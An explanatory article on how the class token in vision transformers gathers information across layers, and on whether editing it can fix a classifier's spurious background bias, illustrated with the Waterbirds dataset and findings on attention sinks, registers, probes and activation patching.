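# The class token as a single point of intervention in vision transformers: what it can correct and what it risks

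## How a vision transformer classifies an image

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and passing the vectors through a stack of layers. Many vision transformers add an extra vector, called the class token and often written [CLS], that doesn't correspond to any square. Most of these models predict the class from the final value of this one vector.

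Suppose a vision transformer sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and labels a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. Nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs had water behind them, so a forest background pushes the answer towards "landbird". An engineer could collect more photographs of waterbirds on land and retrain the network. An easier option is to leave the weights unchanged and alter the class token while the network runs, for example by subtracting the part that encodes the forest. This might take only a few lines of code, and deleting them would undo the change, but it might also fail to help or spoil answers that were right. Judging this option requires understanding how the class token comes to carry the answer.

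### From pixels to class scores

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a network built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The smallest of their three models is called Base. The version of it with patches 16 pixels wide is called ViT-B/16 and has 86 million weights.

ViT-B/16 divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, and a learned matrix maps those values to a patch token, a vector of 768 numbers. The network puts the class token in front of the patch tokens, making 197 tokens in all, and adds a learned position vector to each. Training sets the class token's starting value, which is the same for every image, so at this point the token contains no information about the image being classified.

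The tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer applies attention and then a small feed-forward network. Attention is the only step at which information moves between tokens, and 12 attention heads carry it out in parallel. For every token, an attention head computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, the head multiplies the class token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j, the class token itself included, and turns the results into weights:

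weightⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √64)

output = weight₁v₁ + weight₂v₂ + … + weight₁₉₇v₁₉₇

The softmax function converts a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. If the key of the patch with the gull's beak matches the query well, that patch's value makes up a large share of the output. The layer joins the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, applies another learned matrix and adds the result to the class token. Then the feed-forward network processes each token separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and shrinking it back to 768, and the layer adds the result to that token.

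Because each layer adds to a token and never overwrites it, a token is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Write c₀ for the class token at the start, aₗ for what attention adds to it in layer l, and mₗ for what the feed-forward network adds. The class token after the last layer is then

c₁₂ = c₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

All the information the class token holds about the image enters through the attention terms. The sum is exact, but its later terms depend on earlier ones. Changing the class token after layer 5 can therefore alter everything that layers 6 to 12 add to both the class token and the patch tokens, while changing it after layer 12 alters only the classifier's input.

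The model also applies layer normalisation before each attention step, before each feed-forward step and once at the end. This operation subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, stress that standard models put the class token and the patch tokens through the same operations with the same weights, although the two serve very different purposes.

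The last step is the classifier. Let z be the class token after the final layer normalisation. Then

logits = Wz + b

where the matrix W has one row of 768 numbers per class and b has one number per class. For the bird problem W has two rows; for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, it has 1,000. A logit is a raw score, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The final patch tokens do not appear in the formula at all. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, note that in most vision transformer classifiers the training signal does not even reach the last layer's patch tokens. Whatever the patches contribute to the answer has to pass through the 768 numbers of the class token, which is why an engineer might think of intervening there.

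### Readouts, and models with no class token to edit

That argument holds only if the prediction depends on the class token alone. The readout is the rule that determines which tokens the prediction depends on, and a class token is one option. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the class token to stay close to the text model. When they first tried a plain average of the patch tokens instead, accuracy was very poor, but they traced the failure to the learning rate. With a suitable rate for each, the two readouts worked about equally well.

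Later designers have therefore gone different ways. Swinv2 and PVTv2 have no class token and average their final patch tokens, according to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). DINOv2, a widely used model that Meta trained without labels, has a class token, but Schaffer and colleagues point out that its ready-made classifier takes the class token joined to the patch average. In that case W splits into two blocks:

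logits = W₁z_class + W₂z_patches + b

Editing the final class token does not change the second term, so anything the patch average adds to the score for "landbird" remains.

Attention pooling is the remaining common readout. A learned query weighs the final tokens as an attention head does, and the weighted sum becomes the image vector. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) uses it for Google DeepMind's family of image-text encoders, which have no class token. Such a model still produces a final vector that an engineer could edit, but it has no dedicated vector in which the answer builds up layer by layer. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention pooling. It found that keeping the class token among the pooled tokens mattered for small models, and it kept the token in the B and L sizes but dropped it from the largest, G.

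| Encoder | Class token? | Usual readout |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | yes | class token |
| DINOv2 (2023) | yes | class token and patch average |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | no | attention pooling over patches |
| Perception Encoder B, L (2025) | yes | attention pooling over patches and class token |
| Perception Encoder G (2025) | no | attention pooling over patches |
| DINOv3 (2025) | yes | depends on who builds the classifier |

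DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has a class token and four register tokens, which are extra learned tokens where the network can store information about the whole image. *DINOv3* (2025) tracks ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier on the class token. But Meta released an ImageNet classifier only for the model with 7 billion weights, according to *CanViT* (2026), so users of the smaller models have to train their own. *CanViT* trained its classifiers on class tokens. The popular software library timm instead averages DINOv3's patch tokens by default, according to *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026). Two teams can therefore start from identical weights and build classifiers that respond differently to a change in the final class token, which would completely control one classifier's output and have no effect on the other's.

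The class token is still common but far from universal. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pretrained models, including the recent LingBot-Vision and TIPSv2, and all but SigLIP 2 had a class token. Among the small vision-language models in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), only InternVL3.5 had one. Having a class token also doesn't guarantee that training has shaped it. Masked autoencoders, for example, learn by reconstructing hidden patches, and that objective acts on the patch tokens and not directly on the class token.

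### Classes described in words

OpenAI's CLIP replaces the fixed list of classes with text. It has an image encoder, often a vision transformer, and a text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million images with accompanying text. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts in the same batch. When the image encoder is a vision transformer, the image vector is the final class token after one more learned linear map.

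To sort birds with CLIP, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird." and "A photo of a landbird.", and the text encoder turns each into a vector tₖ. With u for the image vector, the score of class k is the cosine of the angle between the two:

scoreₖ = (u · tₖ) / (‖u‖ ‖tₖ‖)

The model predicts the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Describing each class in a full sentence instead of giving only its name added 1.3 points.

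In effect, the text vectors from CLIP's text encoder, scaled to length one, serve as the rows of W, and b is zero. Most of what is true of editing z in an ordinary classifier therefore also holds for CLIP, except that CLIP also divides the score by the length of the image vector. The check on the readout applies too. The research blog *Lab Note* tested a version of CLIP with a trained classifier that uses the patch average, and shuffling the class tokens between images hardly changed its accuracy.

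### Four meanings of "correct"

The engineer with the misclassified gull may want any of several things, and an edit that achieves one can fail at the rest.

The narrowest aim is to correct the model's answer for a single image whose right label is already known. Because the logits depend only on z, it is easy to find a replacement for z that produces that label. If the image shows a waterbird, the z of any waterbird photograph that the model classifies correctly will work. A corrected answer is therefore almost no evidence that the edit removed the cause of the mistake.

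Removing a systematic bias is harder than correcting a single image, because the same rule has to work on every image with the same fault, including unlabelled ones, without harming the others. If an engineer suppresses "forest" in the class token, the model may classify a gull in a forest correctly but start to misclassify a woodpecker in the same forest. The woodpecker's classification would then be a newly broken prediction, one that was correct before the correction and wrong after it.

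In an attack, someone prepares an image to mislead the model. They may make changes too small to notice, or use a typographic attack, which places a written word such as "landbird" in the picture. An attacker, unlike a bias, can adapt by studying the defence and preparing new images against it, so success on a fixed set of old attacks is weaker evidence than it looks.

Finally, the images may change without deliberate manipulation, such as when drawings replace photographs or when photographs are taken from unusual angles or in poor light. Bolya and colleagues measure how well a model handles such changes by averaging its accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. Their baseline, a plain CLIP model, did much worse on that average than on standard ImageNet. Adding a final training stage at higher resolution raised the six-set average by 1.4 points, but standard accuracy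 by only 0.5.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The gull in the forest comes from Waterbirds, a dataset for testing systematic bias. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study spurious correlations, which are links between a class and an irrelevant cue that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.

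Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of these images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, not a transformer. It classified the training images perfectly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies waterbirds on land as the group where standard training fails. The average barely reflects this failure because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training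 data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points.

Retraining can close much of the gap. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network to minimise the loss on its worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and average accuracy stayed at 96.6%. That method needs a background label for every training image, which an engineer may not have. Editing a vector is appealing partly for this reason.

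Results on Waterbirds tend to overstate how well a correction works, though. Researchers commonly tune their methods on the balanced validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if that set were as skewed as the training data. The mix of species within the rare group can also change. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered that mix, most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

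## How the class token collects information across the layers

At the input, the class token is identical for every photograph, including the misclassified gull. After the last layer, it holds enough information about the bamboo forest to make the model answer "landbird". How that information reached the class token partly determines whether an engineer can subtract it cleanly. One subtraction may be enough if it came from the bamboo patches in one step, but if other tokens hold copies, later layers can add it back.

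### One layer, step by step

An attention head weights each token by how well its key matches the class token's query. In the first layer this query is the same for all images, so the weights for a gull and a woodpecker differ only because their patches have different keys. From the second layer on, the query also depends on what the class token has already collected from the image, which therefore affects what it collects next.

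Write c for the class token before the layer, wⱼ for the weight on token j, and vⱼ for that token's value vector after a learned matrix has mapped it back to 768 numbers. The layer adds the weighted sum of the values to c, a step known as the skip connection. Sorting the terms by kind of token gives

c′ = c + w_class v_class + Σ_patches wⱼvⱼ + Σ_registers wⱼvⱼ

The first two terms come from the class token, the third is the patch contribution and the fourth is the register contribution, which is absent in models without registers, such as ViT-B/16. With 12 heads, every term except c is a sum over the heads. The feed-forward network, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then adds an update that it computes from c′ alone:

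c_new = c′ + MLP(norm(c′))

Apart from a constant offset, the formula for c′ is exact for the given weights, so a researcher can measure how much the patches contributed. The MLP is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split up in the same way.

The attention weights in a head add up to one, so any weight on a register leaves less for the gull's beak. The class token's previous value, c, is always added in full, regardless of these weights, and its influence depends on its length relative to everything attention adds. If c is ten times as long as that addition and at right angles to it, the class token turns by less than six degrees.

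The normalisation at the start of the layer also matters. It applies the same learned factors to the class token and the patch tokens, but makes them less alike. Marouani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two before and after this step. It fell below zero in DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, a supervised classifier, and to about zero in versions of DINOv2 with registers or a modified attention step. Attention then raised the similarity again.

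The same factors can have this effect because the two kinds of token use different dimensions. Some of the 768 or more numbers are large only in patches and others only in the class token, and the two kinds of token share fewer large dimensions in deeper layers. A factor that shrinks a dimension large in only one kind of token barely affects the other. The separation was strongest in the early blocks and near the end. When Marouani and colleagues trained a model with separate normalisation weights for the class token, segmentation (labelling every pixel) improved by 1.1 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. A "forest" direction computed from bamboo patches may lie partly in dimensions the class token hardly uses, so computing it from class tokens looks safer.

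### Attention sinks and registers

A head can't give every token zero weight, even when it has nothing useful to add. Many heads put much of their weight on a few tokens that researchers call attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in vision transformers these often sit on patches of uniform background. It also covers a theory that sinks let a head do almost nothing, because if most of the weight falls on a token with a tiny value vector, the weighted sum is tiny too.

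*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) traces the process in CLIP's ViT-L/14. The vectors of two or three patch tokens per image grow very long from around layer 9, and by layers 11 to 13 these tokens draw a large share of the attention from all other tokens. The value vectors of these patch tokens are then unusually small, which fits the do-nothing theory. When Lu and colleagues masked these tokens, the vectors of other patch tokens grew and those tokens drew the attention instead, in a roughly fixed order.

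But sinks do more than absorb unused attention weight. Timothée Darcet and colleagues, who introduced registers in a 2024 paper, proposed that large models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated their tests on more models. One test trained a linear classifier on a single token per image: the class token, a patch token from the 2% with the longest vectors, or an ordinary patch token.

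| Model | Class token | Very long patch token | Ordinary patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| DINOv2 small | 74.8% | 57.0% | 55.6% |

In the first three models, a classifier can predict the image's class much better from the very long tokens than from ordinary patches. DINOv2 small has no real outliers, so its two kinds of patch hardly differ. The very long tokens have also lost local detail. In DINOv2 giant, a classifier could identify the position of an ordinary patch 45.5% of the time, but that of a very long token only 7.6%.

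Registers give the network somewhere else to store this material. They clean up the patches, but *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that they can move the sink without removing it. The network also discards registers at the output, so their contents can affect a class-token classifier only through the class token. They don't seem to hold much that the class token lacks. When *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* added the registers to the usual readout of DINOv2 base, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.9%. Replacing the class token with the registers gave 83.4%. Even a register added after training can collect a good summary. According to *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026), earlier work found linear probes on such registers competitive with probes on the class token.

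The patches in turn depend on these stores. Wyatt and colleagues removed about 90% of DINOv3's patch tokens halfway through the network and classified images from the average of the rest. The prediction matched the original 49.4% of the time. When they removed the class token and registers at the same point, it matched 3.9% of the time. Because they removed both together, the result doesn't show which mattered more, though the longest vectors were mainly registers. SigLIP 2 has no class token or registers, and its sinks form on patches. Under the same pruning, its predictions matched the original 8.7% of the time. Keeping the five longest patch tokens raised this to 36.6%, while keeping five random ones raised it to 11.7%.

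### Information that flows back into the patches

While the class token collects information from the patches, each patch also computes a query and can copy information from the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that this flow back to the patches helps create the abnormal ones.

One study examined DINOv2's 24-layer large model on 100 photographs. It called a background patch "rogue" if the class token's final attention to it was higher than to any patch of the object. Tracing these patches back through the network showed a consistent order of events. At layers 13 to 15, they put unusually high weight on the class token, up to 0.40. Around layer 17, their vectors began to lengthen sharply. The class token started to concentrate its own attention on them only at about layers 18 to 20.

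To test whether the earlier event caused the later one, Ma and colleagues capped the weight any patch could put on the class token and redistributed the excess proportionally among the other tokens. With no cap, rogue patches had an average length of 523 near the end of the network. Caps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 reduced it to 354, 289 and 173, and blocking this attention completely reduced it to 124. The class token's attention to the rogue patches also fell, from 0.286 to 0.115 of the total, although the intervention didn't change that attention directly.

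This graded response is good evidence that copying from the class token contributes to the problem. It isn't the only cause, because the rogue patches were still about two and a half times as long as ordinary background patches when the path was blocked. Ma and colleagues tested only existing models and did not train one from scratch with the path blocked.

The return path from the class token to the patches matters for any edit made before the last layer. Suppose the engineer subtracts "forest" from the class token after layer 15. In later layers, patches will copy from the edited token, which may spread the correction. But the bamboo patches still contain "forest", as do any patches that copied it earlier. The class token will keep collecting from all of them for nine more layers.

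### What the last layer adds

In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) examined which term in the formula for c′ dominates in the last attention layer of DINOv2. The model comes in four sizes: small (21 million weights), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion).

The first analysis covered the versions with registers and excluded the skip connection. In the small and base models, most of the class token's attention went to patches. In the large and giant models, more went to the registers. The giant model also varied widely between images, with attention going mainly to patches for some and almost none going to them for others.

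A high weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the value vector may be short or may repeat what other tokens supply. Lappe and Giese therefore set the weights on all registers to zero and recorded what the patches produced alone, then did the reverse. They compared each result with the unaltered output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. Let X and Y be matrices with one row per image, each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

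CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ) )

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of image vectors, so it shows which images the model treats as similar. CKA is 1 when the two matrices are the same up to scale and close to 0 when they have little in common. Rotating all the vectors of one set together doesn't change CKA, because their dot products stay the same.

For the small and base models, the patch-only output agreed almost perfectly with the full output. The two agreed less as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output better than the patch-only output did.

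A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese drew one training image and one test image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained a classifier on the full outputs. They then tested it on patch-only and register-only outputs, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. Patch-only outputs did poorly in the large and giant models, which suggests that the patch contribution lacked most of what the classifier had learned to use.

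In one example from the giant model, the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two were nearly at right angles. If the full output is the patch part p plus a remainder r, a cosine of zero requires p · r = −‖p‖². The remainder then cancels the patch part as well as outweighing it. Lappe and Giese say that the gap is not this extreme for every image.

The longest register in the giant model can carry information about individual images even though it is almost identical across them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. Lappe and Giese traced the similarity to a few enormous dimensions that dominate the rest. The normalisation before attention shrinks those dimensions, and the other dimensions can differ between images.

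Models without registers can also bypass the patches through the skip connection. Lappe and Giese compared the length of c with that of the patch contribution in the original DINOv2, also at the last layer. Both mattered in the three smaller models, but c dominated in the giant one. The class token also changed abruptly at the last layer in the smaller models, while in the giant model it approached its final value gradually and nearly reached it by the second-to-last layer. In the CKA comparison, the patch-only output was again less similar to the full output in the larger models.

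A giant model still uses the picture, because its registers and its earlier class token got their information from patches in previous layers. The finding concerns the last layer of one family of models, and the base model, which is the size of ViT-B/16, passed every test. But it suggests that in a very large model, blocking the bamboo patches at the last layer would be too late.

### Why attention maps mislead

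Heat maps of the class token's last-layer attention weights are a popular way to explain a vision transformer's answer, but they show only how the patches are weighted in the patch sum, which is one part of c′ in the formula. In the giant DINOv2 models, the patch sum is the smaller part, and the rest of c′ overrides it. Registers make the map look more trustworthy by removing the odd bright spots from the background, but the map still leaves out the rest of c′.

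The map also assumes that a patch token late in the network still represents its own square of the image, which is mostly untrue of very long patch tokens. Discarding patches of abnormal length won't fully solve this, because *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found patches in DINOv2 large that dominated the attention map but had ordinary lengths.

Comparing vectors directly has a similar problem. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) computed the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the class token, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the box around the labelled object. It did for only 42.7% of images in a supervised ViT, compared with 68.4% in a ResNet, where the average of all positions stands in for the class token. Adding registers to the ViT didn't help (41.5%).

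Shi and colleagues call this lazy aggregation. They argue that training with one label per image gives the network no reason to keep information about the object in the object's own patches, and that unrestricted attention lets this information spread into the more numerous background patches. Results from limiting attention to small windows in every layer partly support this explanation. In a small ViT, the limit raised the share of images whose best-matching patch was on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

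They also describe the background as a shortcut that the model relies on, but their evidence for this is harder to interpret. Accuracy didn't fall when they masked the patches most similar to the class token in the input image, even when they masked more than half of all patches. It fell steeply when they masked the least similar patches instead. If the model needed the background as evidence, removing it should have lowered accuracy. A more natural reading is that the network used those patches as convenient storage and switched to others when they were missing, much as new sinks replaced masked ones in CLIP. So a bamboo patch that closely resembles the gull's class token may have pushed the answer towards "landbird", or it may only be where the network stored a summary of the whole image, including the bird.

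### Reading tokens with a classifier

Linear probes show more directly when class information reaches the class token. Lu and colleagues trained probes at every layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14, separately for the class token and for the average of the ordinary patches. In the middle layers, the probes predicted the image's class less accurately from the class token than from the patch average, and the class token overtook the average only in the last layers. Sinks in the final layers seem to slow the class token down slightly. When Lu and colleagues replaced these sinks with nearby ordinary tokens, CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 37.5% of COCO captions, up from 35.3%.

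A probe has to learn its own weights, and it may pick up information that the model never uses. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, avoided the extra training by applying the model's own classifier to every token at every layer. For a token x, they computed Wx and looked at where the correct class ranked among the K classes:

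score = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / K

A score of 1 means the correct class ranked first. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 67.0% of patch tokens scored 1, although training applied W only to the class token. The figure was 60.7% for ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and 72.6% for the larger ViT-L/16.

Vilas and colleagues then removed attention between different patches in ViT-B/32. The share of patches for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. Removing attention from patches to the class token didn't change this share. Patches therefore get class information from each other without needing the class token. This is compatible with the findings of Ma and colleagues, since attention to the class token can be unnecessary for recognition and still distort a few patches.

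Their next test, which bears directly on the gull, removed all the patches showing the object. The share of surrounding patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 56.2% to 38.7%, so more than a third still identified the missing object. The classifier's weights for a class evidently include its usual surroundings, which is how a forest can raise the score for "landbird" without any evidence from the bird itself.

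The method also separates the effects of attention layers from those of MLPs. Attention layers made weaker changes towards the correct class, but in more tokens and starting earlier. The MLPs made strong changes, concentrated shortly before the last layer. That timing makes sense because the last MLP comes after the final attention step, so its changes to a patch can no longer affect the class token.

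Vilas and colleagues also found that the share of images in which at least one patch ranked the correct class first was higher than the model's accuracy. Some misclassified images therefore have at least one patch that ranks the correct class first. This is easy to achieve with dozens of patches per image, and an engineer still wouldn't know which patch to use.

Schaffer and colleagues object to reading patches in this way because training fits W to the final class token, and nothing requires patches to represent classes in the same form. They tested dozens of pretrained models on images with outlined objects, checking whether the object's patches scored higher on average for the correct class than the background patches did. The object's patches scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, but in only 2.0% for CLIP-B/16, where the score is the similarity to the text vector of the class.

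This reversal also occurs in ordinary classifiers, which aren't trained on text. DeiT-B/16 scored 92.2%, but the smaller DeiT-S/16 scored 1.4%, and a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation method scored 6.4%. The reversed models also classify well, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Schaffer and colleagues proved that such a reversal can be harmless, using a toy transformer with one attention layer. Its value matrix is the identity matrix multiplied by (N + 1)α, where N is the number of patches and α is either positive or at most −1. Every allowed α gives the same optimal logits, but the object's patches score higher than the background on average when α is positive and lower when it is negative. Roughly speaking, when α is negative, the patches hold the evidence with its sign reversed, and the value matrix reverses it again on the way to the class token. As α moves further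 from zero in either direction, the difference between object and background scores shrinks toward zero. The proof shows that both forms are possible, but not which one a real model will take.

Most of the 2023 results hold despite the objection, because Vilas and colleagues relied on plain ViT classifiers, in which object patches do score higher than background patches (97.5% of images for ViT-B/32). The objection also doesn't affect reading the final class token, which is what W is for. But the method can't be applied to CLIP without checking it first. In CLIP, background patches normally score higher than object patches even when the model classifies the image correctly, so a higher score for the bamboo than for the gull doesn't show that the forest caused the mistake.

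## At which layers the class token controls the prediction

To subtract "forest" from the gull's class token, an engineer has to choose a layer. Correcting the mistake early, in the middle layers, may not affect the prediction. Probes can often read the class from the token before the end of the network, but the model doesn't always use the information that a probe can read.

### Why an early edit can wear off

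In a ViT-B/16 whose classifier uses only the class token, an edit to that token after layer 12, the final layer, acts on the classifier's entire input. After an earlier edit, the remaining layers can still add information from the patch tokens to the class token.

Suppose the engineer adds a vector δ to the class token after layer l. Write Δaₖ and Δmₖ for the resulting changes in the attention and feed-forward terms at layer k. The final class token changes by

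Δc₁₂ = δ + Δaₗ₊₁ + Δmₗ₊₁ + … + Δa₁₂ + Δm₁₂

The skip connections carry δ to the final layer, but it can still lose its effect. If the class token is 10 units long after layer 6 and 50 units long after layer 12, an edit of 2 units shrinks from a fifth of the token's length to a twenty-fifth, and the final normalisation scales it down with the rest of the token. The terms added by later layers may also point in the opposite direction to δ and cancel it. The classifier's weights are trained on the final class token, so a vector that represents "forest" after layer 6 may barely affect any logit after layer 12.

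The unedited patches make all this more likely, because the class token keeps taking in "forest" information from the bamboo patches, six more times after an edit at layer 6. Repeating the edit at several layers would counteract this, but it may also affect accuracy.

An early edit to the class token can also affect the output indirectly, by spreading to the patches and returning from them to the class token. This takes two layers, so in a 12-layer model the latest edit that can do this is one made right after layer 10. Some methods depend on this spreading. *[CLS] Token is All You Need for Zero-Shot Semantic Segmentation* (2023) replaces the class token in the shallow layers of CLIP's image encoder with class tokens from the text side, so that the network pays more attention to the region showing the named category.

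### A model that counts

Under the formula, an early edit can fade, persist or grow, so only experiments can show which happens. Activation patching is the usual test. Researchers run the network on two images, copy an internal vector from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run's prediction moves towards the first's, the vector affects the prediction.

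Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, combined this test with linear probes. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/32 to count objects from one to ten. Their 1,000 images, 100 for each count, contained black squares the size of one patch and black rectangles three patches long. Every patch was either completely black or empty, so they knew which tokens covered which object. The model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

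Huang and Chang ran six patching experiments on the basic pair of images, one showing a square (A) and a rectangle (B) and the other showing only the square. In each experiment, they patched one layer at a time and recorded the difference between the logits for "two" and "one".

| What they copied | Direction | Where the answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Object B | two-object image to one-object image | early layers |
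| Empty patches in B's place | one-object image to two-object image | early layers |
| Object A | two-object image to one-object image | middle layers |
| Object A | one-object image to two-object image | middle layers |
| Class token | two-object image to one-object image | final layers |
| Class token | one-object image to two-object image | final layers |

Adding or hiding an object early on naturally changes the count. The results for A are more surprising because A appears in both images. If A's token represented only A, replacing it with another token for A would change nothing. By the middle layers, the token evidently also carries some information about how many objects the image contains.

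In the early layers, the probes could not read the count well from any kind of token. In the middle layers, their accuracy on the class token rose sharply to more than 90%, where guessing would give 10%, while their accuracy on the object patches improved only slowly. Yet replacing the class token in these layers did not change the answer, whereas replacing a single object patch did, even though the probes read the count poorly from those patches. In the final layers, accuracy on the object patches also passed 90%, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

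In images with more objects, each patch carried only part of the count. In one test, the source image had a rectangle and two squares, and the target had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token raised the answer from one to two at layers 8 and 9, but never to three. When the source had a rectangle and three squares, copying the tokens for the rectangle and one square gave an answer of three at layers 7 and 8, two at layer 9, and one from layer 10 onwards. The general pattern held across 20 image pairs.

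Huang and Chang suggest that replacing the class token has a weaker effect in the middle layers because attention is still writing new signals from the patches into it. They call this interpretation preliminary. It is the overwriting argument from above, and their results for object A support it by showing that patches in those layers hold information that can change the answer.

The model might not use the count in the middle-layer class token, or it might use that count but have enough copies elsewhere to outweigh a wrong one. Replacing one token at a time can't separate these explanations, but the engineer's edit to the class token alone would fail under either. A bigger reason for caution is that the experiments tested counting, which requires evidence from the whole image. Recognising a forest may not, so the class token could start to control the prediction at a different layer for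 the gull.

### Shuffling class tokens between photographs

A January 2026 post on the research blog Lab Note, *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, reports a similar test on ImageNet photographs. The author ran five pretrained models on random batches of 128 images, shuffled the class tokens within the batch at one chosen layer, and then let the network finish. The gull might therefore receive a teapot's class token. With 1,000 classes, an image has less than a 1% chance of receiving a token from its own class, including the chance that it gets its own token back.

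In all five models, the accuracy of linear probes on the class token rose gradually from layer to layer. But shuffling class tokens between photographs measurably reduced the models' accuracy only when it was done in the last layers.

The models didn't all use the same readout, which affects how much each result means:

| Model | Readout in the test |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class token |
| BEiT base | class token |
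| DeiT base, distilled | class token and a second learned token, averaged |
| DINOv2 base | class token joined to the patch average |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | patch average |

For DeiT and DINOv2, the other part of the readout could have hidden damage to the class token, so the test was repeated with that part switched off. Accuracy still held up when the shuffling came early, apart from a roughly constant loss in DINOv2 from removing the patch average. Shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the procedure separated images from their class tokens.

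The CLIP test used a classifier that reads only the patch average, so changing the final class token couldn't affect the prediction. CLIP's own zero-shot method does read the class token, although the post describes the token as never used. Inserting other images' class tokens at earlier layers did little damage to CLIP's patches, but this is weak evidence about CLIP in normal use, because the patch-average classifier had poor accuracy and a probe on the final class token did better.

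The same post shows why an edit that suits one layer may not suit another. When the author applied ViT-B/16's own classifier to the class token at layer 5, the correct class ranked first for only about 10% of images. The correct class scored about 0.95 on the rank measure that Vilas and colleagues use, meaning that around 50 of the 1,000 classes ranked above it on average. Probes trained separately for each layer did much better, so much of the class information is present early but in a different form. If the engineer computes a "forest" direction from final class tokens and subtracts it at layer 5, the edit may remove the wrong information.

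### What shuffling leaves in place

The title of the post is stronger than its evidence. To see why, write the class token of image i at some layer as

cᵢ = μ + dᵢ

where μ is the average class token over all images at that layer and dᵢ is whatever is particular to image i. Shuffling gives image i the token μ + dⱼ from another image j. The particular part changes, but μ stays exactly as it was, and every image still receives a token that is normal for that layer. The experiment shows that the network can do without the right dᵢ in its early and middle layers. It doesn't show that the network can do without μ, which may, for example, help set the queries that determine which patches the class token attends to.

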